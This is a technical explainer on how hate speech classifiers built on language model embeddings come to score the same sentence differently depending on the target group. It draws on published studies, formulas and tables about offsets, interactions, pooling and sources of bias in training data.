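# Why hate speech classifiers built on language model embeddings score the same sentence differently for different target groups

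## How an embedding-based hate speech classifier works

Hate speech classifiers are programs that estimate whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group. Social media platforms use them to filter posts or flag them for human moderators, and AI companies use them to check what users and chatbots write. Social scientists use them to count hateful posts in collections too large to read. One common design uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, to convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A small trained model, called the head, then computes a hate score from the embedding. Replacing only the group named in a sentence often changes the score.

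### Targets, predicates and swaps

Definitions of hate speech differ mainly over which groups they cover. OpenAI's current guide to its moderation service defines hate as content that promotes or incites hatred based on one of eight grounds: caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation. A group defined by one of these grounds is a protected group. The rule covers race in general, so it applies equally to white people and Black people. Hostility toward chess players, the guide's example of an unprotected group, counts as harassment instead. Other definitions are broader. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, which describes a public collection of annotated social media comments, also lists age and political ideology among the identities that a comment can target.

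In the sentence "Muslims are stupid", Muslims are the target and "are stupid" is the predicate, the part that describes the target. A target swap replaces the group and keeps every other word. "Muslims live on my street" and "Christians live on my street" are a harmless pair that should both score low. "Muslims are stupid" and "White people are stupid" are a hostile pair, and a classifier that applied one standard to both groups would score them about the same. Target sensitivity is the change in score or decision that a swap causes. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) reports hate probabilities of 0.68 for "Muslims are stupid" and 0.53 for "White people are stupid".

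### From sentence to score

Their classifier used NV-Embed, an embedding model from Lee, Roy and colleagues' *NV-Embed* (2024). A tokenizer first splits "Muslims are stupid" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through the layers of Mistral 7B, an LLM with seven billion parameters. In every layer, the attention operation mixes some information from other tokens into each token's vector. A text-generating LLM has a causal mask that limits this mixing to earlier tokens, because the model must predict the next word without access to it. Lee and colleagues removed the mask, so the final vectors for "Muslims" and "stupid" each depend on the other word. Replacing "Muslims" with another group therefore also changes the vectors of the words that stay the same.

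The last layer produces one vector per token, but the head needs a single vector for the whole text, so pooling reduces them to one. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, which can dilute an important phrase in a long text. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of a marker at the end of the text, which can give the final words too much weight. NV-Embed adds a step before averaging, in which it compares each token vector with 512 learned vectors, replaces it with a weighted mixture of those and passes the result through a small network. The choice of pooling method made less than a point of difference on the benchmark's twelve classification tasks, where the second version of NV-Embed averaged 90.37 with the extra step, 89.49 with plain mean pooling and 90.10 with last-token pooling.

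For a model of this size, the embedding has 4,096 numbers. *LLMs and Finetuning* (2023) used LLaMA embeddings of the same length as input to a hate speech head in an early version of the design. Information about concepts such as "religion" or "insult" is spread across many of these numbers, with no single number representing either one.

The simplest head is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the products, along with a constant. The sum is the logit, *z*, and a fixed formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

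*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels human annotators gave to a set of example texts.

The operator then sets a threshold, often 0.5, above which a text counts as hateful. Both sentences in the hostile pair count as hateful at a threshold of 0.5, but only the sentence about Muslims does at 0.6. The same target sensitivity can therefore be obvious to users of one system and invisible to users of another, even when both systems produce the same scores.

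NV-Embed lets users put an instruction in front of the text, such as a request to classify it. The model leaves the instruction's tokens out of the pooled embedding, but they still influence the other tokens through attention, so the same sentence has a different embedding under a different instruction. Lee and colleagues also included ToxicConversations, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, in NV-Embed's training data, and trained the model to place each comment near the text of its correct label. The model therefore already partly separated abusive from harmless text before anyone attached a hate speech head.

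### Yang's classifier

Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, used the simplest version of this design. Yang converted comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into embeddings with NV-Embed-v2, which at the time led a public ranking of embedding models, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human annotations. Training changed only the weights of the head and left the language model frozen. The classifier's predictions matched the annotations for 93.83% of the training set and 94.14% of the test set.

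Yang describes the data as 135,556 annotated comments, but that is the number of annotations. According to Hugging Face, the public release holds 39,565 distinct comments labelled by 7,912 annotators, an average of about 3.4 annotations per comment. According to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), annotators rated each comment on ten scales, including insult, dehumanization and violence, and a statistical model combined the ratings into one continuous score, adjusted for how strict each annotator was. A score above 0.5 roughly corresponds to hate speech, and a score from −1 to 0.5 is neutral or ambiguous.

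The 94% is hard to interpret because Yang does not report how the data were split, what instruction, if any, preceded each comment, or, most importantly, what rule turned the annotations into a yes-or-no label. If Yang assigned annotations to the training and test sets at random, many comments would appear in both, and the classifier would be tested partly on comments it had already seen. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang treats a column that records whether a comment targets Black people as if it recorded hate speech against them. If the training labels came from the same column, the classifier learned to recognize comments that target Black people, which is a different and probably easier task than recognizing hate.

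Yang also reread a random sample of the test comments on which the classifier and the annotators disagreed, and sided with the classifier about 70% of the time. This suggests that some of the remaining 6% are annotation errors, although the 70% figure rests on one reader's judgment. The classifier did worse on short comments that contained a racial slur, which Yang attributes to the way developers align language models. Yang reports no accuracy, recall or false positive rate for separate target groups.

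### Four embedding models, frozen and fine-tuned

Cheremetiev and colleagues tested the design more thoroughly on implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language without openly abusive words. They compared four embedding models of increasing size: E5 (560 million parameters), Stella (1.5 billion), Jasper (2 billion) and NV-Embed (7 billion). They paired every text with the same instruction, to classify it as "no hate or hate". They pooled the token vectors with a normalized sum for the three smaller models and used NV-Embed's built-in pooling. The head had two layers with a nonlinear step between them and produced one number for each class.

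They trained each system in two ways. In the frozen version, they adjusted only the head. In the fine-tuned version, they also adjusted the embedding model, which changed the embeddings to suit the task. The paper's term for the frozen version is "linear probing", which Yang also uses, but a two-layer head of this kind is not linear.

The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains tweets from accounts linked to US extremist groups. SBIC contains Reddit and Twitter posts that annotators rated for offensiveness. DynaHate contains examples that annotators wrote to fool a classifier, often by changing a few words so that the correct label flipped. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. The table gives macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. For the hateful class, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are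 hateful) with recall (the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags). The first figure in each cell is for the frozen version and the second is for the fine-tuned one.

| Dataset | E5 | Stella | Jasper | NV-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | 72.76 / 79.58 | 79.15 / 79.70 | 78.32 / 81.68 | 79.83 / 81.19 |
| SBIC | 80.92 / 86.68 | 85.69 / 86.82 | 85.44 / 86.91 | 85.62 / 87.02 |
| DynaHate | 75.18 / 86.15 | 83.15 / 89.11 | 82.41 / 88.88 | 83.49 / 90.39 |
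| ToxiGen | 80.26 / 82.43 | 84.00 / 87.52 | 83.42 / 87.46 | 85.49 / 86.70 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case. For NV-Embed, the gain was under 1.5 points on three datasets and almost 7 points on DynaHate. A likely reason is that a frozen embedding places sentences that differ by a word or two close together, which makes them hard for the head to separate when those words decide the label. The gain was also larger when the test data came from a new source. After training on IHC, the frozen NV-Embed classifier scored 76.57 on ToxiGen and 65.61 on DynaHate, while the fine-tuned one scored 84.84 and 72.62. Swap tests use short artificial sentences that resemble neither tweets nor forum posts, so these cross-dataset results are a better guide than the table to how well such a classifier performs on them.

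The paper contains one short passage on target sensitivity. With the predicate "are stupid", the NV-Embed classifier gave 0.69 for Jews, 0.68 for Muslims, 0.65 for Black people, 0.55 for "Gay" and 0.53 for white people, while "They are stupid" scored 0.41. The spread depended on the predicate. With "are superior", Muslims scored 0.71 and white people 0.69. With "The state should refuse entry to", Jews scored 0.70 and white people 0.61. These are a few handwritten sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and Cheremetiev and colleagues do not specify whether the classifier was frozen or which training set it used. The examples show that a classifier built on LLM embeddings can be sensitive to the target, but there are too few of them to rank the groups.

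### Other kinds of hate speech classifier

The frozen design is still used. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) pairs off-the-shelf embeddings with CatBoost, a decision-tree method, for texts in Lithuanian, Russian and English. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) compares embedding models with a simple regression head on Arabic memes, and a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with mean pooling did best. However, most published swap tests concern one of three other kinds of system.

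Fine-tuned encoders are the oldest of these. An encoder such as BERT is a smaller language model that researchers usually train in full, together with its head, on labelled hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a linear head takes as input the vector of a marker at the start of the text. *SoftHateBench* (2026) includes the fine-tuned encoders HateBERT and HateRoBERTa among its baselines. The internal steps resemble those of an embedding-based classifier, but training on hate speech data changes the representation of every word, including the names of groups. If one group appears mostly in hateful examples, fine-tuning can build that pattern into the encoder itself. A frozen model keeps whatever associations it had, and the head can only give them more or less weight.

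A prompted classifier has no separate head. The user asks an LLM a question, and the LLM generates an answer. The prompt in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) begins "Is the following text hateful or not? Just answer in Yes or No." A yes-or-no answer hides any change too small to turn a yes into a no. Safety training can also affect the result. Cheremetiev and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted LLMs focused so heavily on sensitive groups that they labelled harmless statements as hate. Users can include their own definition of hate speech in the prompt, but a definition may not help. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested models that choose among fixed answers according to written criteria, and found that adding a dataset's definition did not reliably improve classification.

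Results vary even among systems built on LLMs, depending on how they are built. Cheremetiev and colleagues also attached their classification head to three text-generating models, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3, and fine-tuned everything. The best of the three scored 78.39 on IHC, below the 79.83 that NV-Embed scored without fine-tuning.

The remaining kind is the commercial moderation service, which takes a customer's text and returns scores or labels, usually with little information about how it computed them. *Text Moderation*, from the company Hive, describes a service with separate heads for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, some of which return a severity level from 0 to 3. A swap test on a commercial service measures the whole product, including the provider's policy. For example, replacing "Muslims" with "chess players" in a hostile sentence should lower the hate score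 from OpenAI's service, because its rules put hostility toward chess players in another category.

A swap test on one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the others. It can show that a fault is possible and worth checking for, but the size of a gap and the order in which groups rank may differ in another system, because they depend on the training data, on whether the language model was frozen and on how the system produces its output.

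### What OpenAI has published about its moderation classifier

Researchers often test OpenAI's moderation service, which is a separate product from the embeddings OpenAI sells. A classifier built on those embeddings is an embedding-based classifier in the sense used here.

OpenAI described the architecture in some detail once, for its 2022 version, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The team started from a small GPT model, replaced its output layer with eight heads, one for each category of content, and fine-tuned the model on labelled data. Each head had a hidden layer of 256 units and a single output. This resembles the pipeline above, except that the language model was not frozen. The team also reported target sensitivity in earlier versions, which had classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with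 high confidence, and added synthetic training sentences to counter it.

Much less is public about the current model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as based on GPT-4o, with "GPT-based classifiers" and scores calibrated to match the actual likelihood of a violation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers the training data in general terms, the categories and the test results. It does not describe the layers, pooling or heads, and refers readers to the 2022 paper for further details. It acknowledges that the model may still have a bias toward certain demographic attributes. It is not publicly known whether the GPT-4o-based model kept the eight-head design. OpenAI also warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that they may need to adjust their thresholds,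 so the results of a swap test on the service apply to the version running that day.

### Why high accuracy does not mean equal treatment

A classifier can be right 94% of the time overall and still treat groups very differently. Suppose it makes 600 errors on a test set of 10,000 comments, 400 of which are about one small group. If 200 of the errors are on comments about that group, the classifier is right on only half of those comments but on almost 96% of the rest.

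Accuracy is even less informative when hate is rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of cases. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.83% accurate but have a recall of zero. Academic datasets contain far more hate, but about 71% of the IHC tweets are still not hateful, so labelling every tweet harmless gives about 71% accuracy. Yang does not report the share of non-hateful examples in the Measuring Hate Speech data, so readers cannot tell how much better 94% accuracy is than always guessing the more common label.

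Reporting accuracy separately for each group would only partly help. A classifier could be 90% accurate for two groups while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing hateful comments about the other. Real comments about different groups also differ in wording, length and tone, so a gap in accuracy may come from the rest of the comment rather than the group it targets. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far a score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, "Muslims are stupid" at 0.68 and "White people are stupid" at 0.53 both count as correctly flagged hate speech, so the 0.15 difference between them doesn't affect accuracy.

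## How a group name changes the score

The head of an embedding-based classifier receives only the embedding, so replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" can change the score only by changing the embedding. The simplest head, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A change in one of the embedding's numbers therefore affects the sum in proportion to that number's weight, and changes in different numbers can cancel out. Two groups can get nearly equal scores in one sentence and very different scores in another because the effect of the swap on the embedding depends on the rest of the sentence. The same change in the sum also moves the score less when the score is already close to 0 or 1.

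### The gap between two swapped sentences

Write *x*(A) for the embedding of a sentence about group A and *x*(B) for the embedding of the same sentence about group B. The logit for group A is *w*·*x*(A) + *b*, where *w*·*x*(A) is shorthand for the weighted sum. Subtracting one logit from the other removes the constant *b*:

*z*(A) − *z*(B) = *w*·(*x*(A) − *x*(B))

A group name therefore changes the score only to the extent that it moves the embedding in the direction of the head's weights. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers and the head's weights were 2 and 0. If swapping one group name for another increased the first number by 0.9 and the second by 5, the logit would increase by 1.8. The larger change in the second number would have no effect because its weight is 0.

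A large change in the embedding can leave the score unchanged, while a small one can reverse the decision, because the effect depends on the classifier head's weights. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, ignores those weights, so it is a poor guide to how much the score will change when the target group changes.

### Offset and interaction

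Part of the score gap between groups may stay the same from sentence to sentence. This is clearest in older classifiers. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) examines, among other systems, a logistic regression on a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order. Each word has its own weight, so swapping one group name for another changes the logit by the difference between their weights, regardless of the other words in the sentence. A fixed difference like this is a group offset.

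LLM embeddings allow more than that. Attention mixes the group name with the predicate, so the same swap can move the embedding one way in "are stupid" and another way in "are superior". The part of the gap that depends on the pairing is an interaction. For group *g* and predicate *p*, the logit splits into three terms:

*z*(*g*, *p*) = *c*(*p*) + *a*(*g*) + *i*(*g*, *p*)

Here *c*(*p*) is the average logit for predicate *p* across all groups tested. The offset *a*(*g*) is the average difference between group *g*'s logits and those predicate averages. The interaction *i*(*g*, *p*) is what remains of the pair's logit after subtracting *c*(*p*) and *a*(*g*).

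To find out whether the offsets or the interactions dominate, a tester puts every group into every template and records the logits in a grid. Without interaction, the gap between any two groups is the same for every predicate. If the gap changes size or sign, the tester can compare the variation in the offsets with the variation in the remainders. A stricter check is to estimate the offsets from half the templates and see how well they predict the gaps in the other half. Because the offsets are averages over the predicates, they depend on which predicates the tester chose.

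The few scores that Cheremetiev and colleagues published for their NV-Embed classifier give a rough illustration. When the scores are converted back to logits, the gap between Muslims and white people is 0.63 for "are stupid" but only 0.10 for "are superior". The gap between Jews and white people is 0.68 for "are stupid" and 0.40 for "The state should refuse entry to". A fixed offset for each group could explain why sentences about white people score lower every time, but not why the size of the gap varies by a factor of more than six.

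A quicker way to estimate an offset is to score the group name on its own. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) did this with toxicity classifiers that learned their own word vectors. One classifier, trained to give similar logits to sentences with swapped identity words, gave single identity words an average toxicity of 0.12. Another, which replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, gave the placeholder 0.54. The grid is more reliable because a bare name is unlike the whole comments a model is trained on and covers only one context.

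Testers often have only yes-or-no decisions, which give a weaker test than scores. If each group name only added a fixed offset to the score, and women had the lowest offset, a classifier that missed a hateful sentence about any other group would also miss the same sentence about women. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, put seven groups into 325 hateful templates and ran them through four prompted classifiers. One of these, Hy4 Preview, changed its verdict with the group on 34 templates (10.5%). It missed the sentence about women on 30 of them, and on the other four it caught the sentence about women but missed it for at least one other group. A low offset for women would produce nearly the same pattern.

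The models' stated reasons suggest instead that the group name interacts with the rest of the sentence. Wang and Song found that models described "[GROUP] like you" as an attack on one individual when the group was women, but as an attack on a group when it was trans people. A stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, though, so only the logits can show whether there is an interaction.

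*Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates something closer to the offset. It treats LLMs as raters of hateful comments and fits a statistical model with a separate term for each pairing of rater and target group. The term measures how much stricter or more lenient the LLM is when a comment targets that group, and it was most pronounced for Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1. Because the term covers all comments about a group, it doesn't show whether the leniency depends on the predicate.

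### Why borderline sentences show the largest gaps

The curve that converts logits to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same gap in logits can produce a large or negligible gap in probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Group A has an offset of +1.2, group B has an offset of −0.6, and there is no interaction, so the gap in logits is 1.8 in every row.

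| Predicate's logit | Probability for group A | Probability for group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When the predicate is borderline, with a logit of 0.5, the sentence about group A scores above the 0.5 threshold and the one about group B scores below it. The classifier therefore wrongly flags the sentence about group A if the predicate is harmless, and misses the one about group B if it is hateful. When the predicate is a blunt insult, with a logit of 4, both sentences score near 1 and the classifier appears unbiased, although the group offsets have not changed.

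At a threshold of 0.5, the decision depends on the group whenever the predicate's own logit lies between −1.2 and 0.6. Raising the threshold only shifts this range. At a threshold of 0.9, it runs from about 1.0 to 2.8, so the predicate with a logit of 2, which was above the old threshold for both groups, now counts as hateful for only one.

A swap test that uses only extreme insults and plainly friendly sentences will therefore show small gaps in probability and few changed decisions, even if the classifier has large offsets. Mild or ambiguous predicates show the offsets more clearly. Comparing logits also avoids the problem, provided the system reports probabilities with enough decimal places to convert them to logits.

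### Pooling, sentence length, the head and fine-tuning

With mean pooling, the logit is the average of each token's contribution, plus a constant. Suppose swapping one group name for another changed only that name's token vector and produced a logit gap of 1.8 in a four-token sentence. In a 20-token text, the same change would produce a gap of 0.36. Real gaps should shrink more slowly as texts get longer, because attention lets the swap change the other tokens' vectors too. The content of the added words also affects the logit and can move it toward or away from the threshold.

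Group names also differ in length. "White people" is two words and "Muslims" is one, so swapping them slightly changes the predicate's weight in the average. Last-token pooling doesn't average, so the group affects the result only through the information about it that attention carries to the end marker. Some systems rescale every embedding to the same length, as Cheremetiev and colleagues did for three of their four models. Dividing by the number of tokens then has no effect, and only the group's share of the total matters.

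The simple formula does not hold exactly for a head with more than one layer. For a small change in the embedding, the gap is still roughly a set of weights multiplied by the change, but the weights now depend on the sentence, so the same change can raise the score of one sentence and not affect another. This means a nonlinear head can add some interaction between group and predicate, whereas with a linear head any such interaction must come from the embedding model.

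Fine-tuning changes a model's embeddings as well as its weights, so a gap measured on the frozen version is a poor guide to the gap in the fine-tuned one. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025) show how much the embeddings can change in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and collected the 196 test comments it misclassified. They represented these errors as vectors in several ways, including with embeddings from a separate sentence embedding model that they had not trained on hate speech, and clustered each set of vectors by similarity.

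The clusters of frozen embeddings mainly followed the target group. When human annotators saw four comments from one cluster and one from another, they found the odd one out 67.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The vectors from the fine-tuned classifier's last layer clustered by predicted label instead. In those clusters, 96.59% of the comments had their cluster's majority label, and annotators found the odd one out only 27.8% of the time.

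Fine-tuning had evidently organized the vectors around the classification decision and made the target group less prominent. The fine-tuned classifier could still be sensitive to the group, because any remaining information about it might lie along the direction that determines the label. The sample is small, with about ten comments per cluster for the frozen embeddings, and Otey and colleagues saw no such pattern in the equivalent embeddings of 106 Arabic errors.

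### What embeddings record about the target

A head can respond to the target only if the embedding contains information about it. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) tested whether it does in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*. They trained small classifiers to identify which groups a text mentioned or targeted, using mean-pooled embeddings from frozen models, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. They compared a linear classifier with one that had a hidden layer, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and, for random guessing, equals the share of texts that involve the group.

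| Dataset | Type of text | Llama | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoQueer | Handwritten stereotypes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StereoSet | Handwritten stereotypes | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Handwritten stereotypes | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets | 0.20 | 0.23 |

These are the linear classifier's scores. Overall, it did as well as the classifier with a hidden layer, or very slightly better, so a linear head can usually extract most of the group information that a slightly more complex head could. However, the classifier with a hidden layer did better on Jigsaw, the largest dataset, and with one of the smaller Llama models.

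The embeddings may still contain the information despite the low scores on social media posts. Annotators disagree about whom a post targets, many posts never name the group, and a rare group has a low baseline. Swap tests use short sentences that name the group, so they are more like the handwritten datasets, where the group could often be recovered almost perfectly.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, obtained a similar result on ToxiGen's machine-generated statements. For each of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1, they averaged the final-layer vectors and trained a linear classifier to distinguish five racial and ethnic categories. Accuracy was about 75% for each model. Their "Middle Eastern" category combined statements about Middle Eastern people, Jews and Muslims, so the figure is for broader categories than the individual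 groups compared in a swap test.

Embeddings may record that a text mentions a group better than they record why. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* covers 903 synthetic requests for help with decisions, in which a demographic detail was either incidental or subtly relevant to the decision. Linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models scored 0.93 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers on off-the-shelf sentence embeddings scored only 0.71 to 0.72, below the 0.82 for a simple bag of words. These texts were not hate speech, but if the same weakness affected hate speech classifiers, a classifier head would learn "mentions Muslims" more easily than "attacks Muslims", and harmless sentences about a frequently attacked group would score too high.

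None of these results shows that a group's direction in the embedding also encodes a judgment about the group. An older paper, *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), looked for such a judgment. It trained a linear classifier on pairs of harmless items, such as happy and sad emotions, to predict which one a model represented as more positive. The classifier's logit was its weights multiplied by the difference between two internal vectors, the same form as the score gap between two sentences with swapped group names. The paper then applied the trained weights to pairs of countries, religions and political views.

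With vectors from Mistral 7B, European countries won 65.6% of comparisons with African ones, and Western countries won 59.7% against Eastern ones. The model itself declined to answer such questions. Most of the other twelve models also favored Europe, but one version of CodeLLaMA favored Africa in 59.9% of comparisons, so the preference varies between models. NV-Embed is also built on Mistral 7B, but Tang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version and took vectors from its middle layers, so their percentages don't apply to NV-Embed's sentence embeddings.

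### Encoded information that does not change the decision

A model can hold information about a group without using it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, asked Google's Gemma 3 to approve or deny mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one applicant had a name associated with white people and the other a name associated with Black people. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white-associated name and 10 in favor of the Black-associated name.

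Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the margin between the logits for "approve" and "deny". Their regression had one term for race and further terms for race at each credit score level, the same split into offset and interaction. The differences were statistically insignificant for both the decisions and the margins.

The internal vectors did differ. The average difference between the two sets grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Adding this difference to the model's middle layers turned almost all of a sample of approvals for white names into denials. The difference between *x*(A) and *x*(B) in the earlier formula could therefore have changed the model's decisions, but in normal use it had almost no effect on them.

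This is good evidence against inferring bias from encoding alone. It is less reassuring for embedding-based classifiers, because they add a new head with its own weights. Training that head on hate speech labels could give weight to a group direction that doesn't affect the language model's own output, particularly if the labels link that group with hate. Whether this happens depends on the labelled data and on the layer that supplies the embedding.

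### The nearest tests on frozen embeddings

Swapping the target group in a sentence and scoring each version with a hate speech classifier built on frozen embeddings would directly show how the group name changes the score, but searches turned up no published test of this kind. The closest is the set of sentences scored by Cheremetiev and colleagues, who did not specify whether they had frozen the embedding model.

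*What is in a name?* (2025) compares embeddings directly, without a classifier head, and changes personal names rather than group names. It compares a short story with two variants, one with the same plot but different names and one that keeps the name Alejandro but has the opposite meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small gave the original a similarity of 0.755 with the renamed story and 0.826 with the opposite story. The larger version gave 0.741 and 0.808. Changing a name can evidently move an embedding further than reversing the meaning does. The test doesn't show whether group names have the same effect, or whether the embedding would move in a direction that changes a hate speech classifier's score.

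The best evidence about a classifier head trained on frozen embeddings comes from *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study by Google researchers. They asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, whether online comments were toxic, and scored the comments in two ways. One score was the model's preference for "Yes" or "No". The other came from a logistic regression trained on toxicity labels, using the model's last-layer activations as the embedding. Both methods used the same language model and the same wording, so comparing them isolates much of what the trained head contributes.

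The table shows the rate at which each version wrongly flagged harmless comments about a group, divided by the rate for the corresponding majority group (Christians, for religion). A value of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Group mentioned | Prompted classifier | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Hindu | 1.39 | 1.46 |
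| Gay or lesbian | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Female | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Latino | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The trained head widened the spread between groups in both directions, with a higher ratio for Muslims and a much lower one for Asian people. It was also the more accurate of the two overall, so its higher accuracy did not bring more equal treatment. A head that had learned a different offset for each group from its training labels would produce this kind of spread.

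However, these were real comments, not sentences with the group name swapped. A group whose harmless comments often discuss violence or politics could have a high false positive rate even if its name had no effect on the score. The harmless comments in the table are also only those that no rater called toxic. The ratios show that a head on frozen embeddings can make very unequal errors, but not how much of the inequality comes from the group name.

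## Where the link between a group name and hate is learned

An embedding-based classifier can pick up a link between a group name and hate at several stages. The language model first learns how people use the name from its pretraining text, the large collection of documents it learns to predict. Developers then train the model further to produce embeddings, sometimes using comments labelled for toxicity. Finally, the classifier head learns from hate speech data, whose labels depend on who annotated it.

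### Pretraining text

A model that predicts words has to learn which words tend to appear near each other. If a group's name often appears in text about violence, associating the two helps the model predict the rest of a sentence. This is true whether the text attacks the group, reports attacks on it or describes a war where many of its members live. A classification head later trained to detect hate can give this association weight, even though it isn't a judgment about the group.

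The evidence about this stage is indirect. Tang and colleagues found that vectors from Mistral 7B ranked European countries above African ones, and this ranking presumably came at least partly from pretraining text. In the Google study of PaLM 2, the model flagged harmless comments about Muslims more often than those about Christians, even without a head trained on toxicity labels. The head's training data therefore cannot be the only source of the gap in that system. However, PaLM 2 may have learned from other toxicity labels earlier, and the comments about the two groups may have differed in content.

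### Yang's alignment hypothesis

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model further so that it follows instructions and avoids producing abusive text, a process called alignment. Yang suggests that alignment also makes models worse at recognizing slurs, which would explain the classifier's errors on short comments that contain them. Yang calls this a conjecture once but elsewhere concludes that alignment makes models less able to detect obvious racial slurs and that the problem is widespread in open-source models.

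The evidence for this is a few prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers trained to follow instructions. Yang's classifier uses NV-Embed, which Lee and colleagues built from the pretrained Mistral 7B, so the prompts tested a different model. Even for an aligned model, a refusal to discuss slurs is weak evidence of what its embeddings encode. For example, Tang and colleagues recovered a ranking of countries from the internal vectors of a model that declined to give one.

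Another, simpler explanation is that many slurs, as Yang notes, have a very different meaning when members of a group use them among themselves, and a comment of a few words gives a classifier little context for telling these uses apart. A proper test would take embeddings from the pretrained and aligned versions of one model, train identical classifier heads on them and compare recall on comments that contain slurs.

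### Toxicity data in the embedding model

A frozen embedding model can still carry bias from toxicity labels if its developers trained it on them. Lee and colleagues trained NV-Embed on 50,000 examples from ToxicConversations, the largest of their twelve classification datasets. Google's Jigsaw took the comments in that dataset from Civil Comments, a platform for comments on news articles, and used them in a 2019 competition on unintended bias in toxicity classification.

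Training the model to place each comment near its correct label reinforces any feature that helps separate toxic comments from harmless ones. If comments that mention Muslims are toxic more often than other comments, moving every mention of Muslims slightly toward "toxic" reduces the average error. A classifier head trained later on different data would start from embeddings that already contain the link between the group name and toxicity.

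The effect may be small, because ToxicConversations makes up only about 2% of the examples that Lee and colleagues list. Comparing NV-Embed with a version trained without this dataset would show how much the dataset contributes to target sensitivity. Outsiders cannot check which toxicity data many other models were trained on. Lee and colleagues name several leading embedding models whose training mix is undisclosed, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Stella, one of the four models that Cheremetiev and colleagues tested.

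### Label imbalance

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gave the first clear account of how labelled data can teach a classifier to treat a group name as a sign of toxicity. The team at Jigsaw used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced the error to an imbalance in the labelled data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

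The table converts their percentages into approximate counts per 100,000 comments. It assumes that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test set.

| Comments containing | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 288 | 212 | 58% |
| "homosexual" | 77 | 123 | 38% |
| "muslim" | 19 | 81 | 19% |
| "white" | 86 | 614 | 12% |
| "black" | 67 | 533 | 11% |
| "heterosexual" | 2 | 28 | 6% |
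| Any words | 9,600 | 90,400 | 9.6% |

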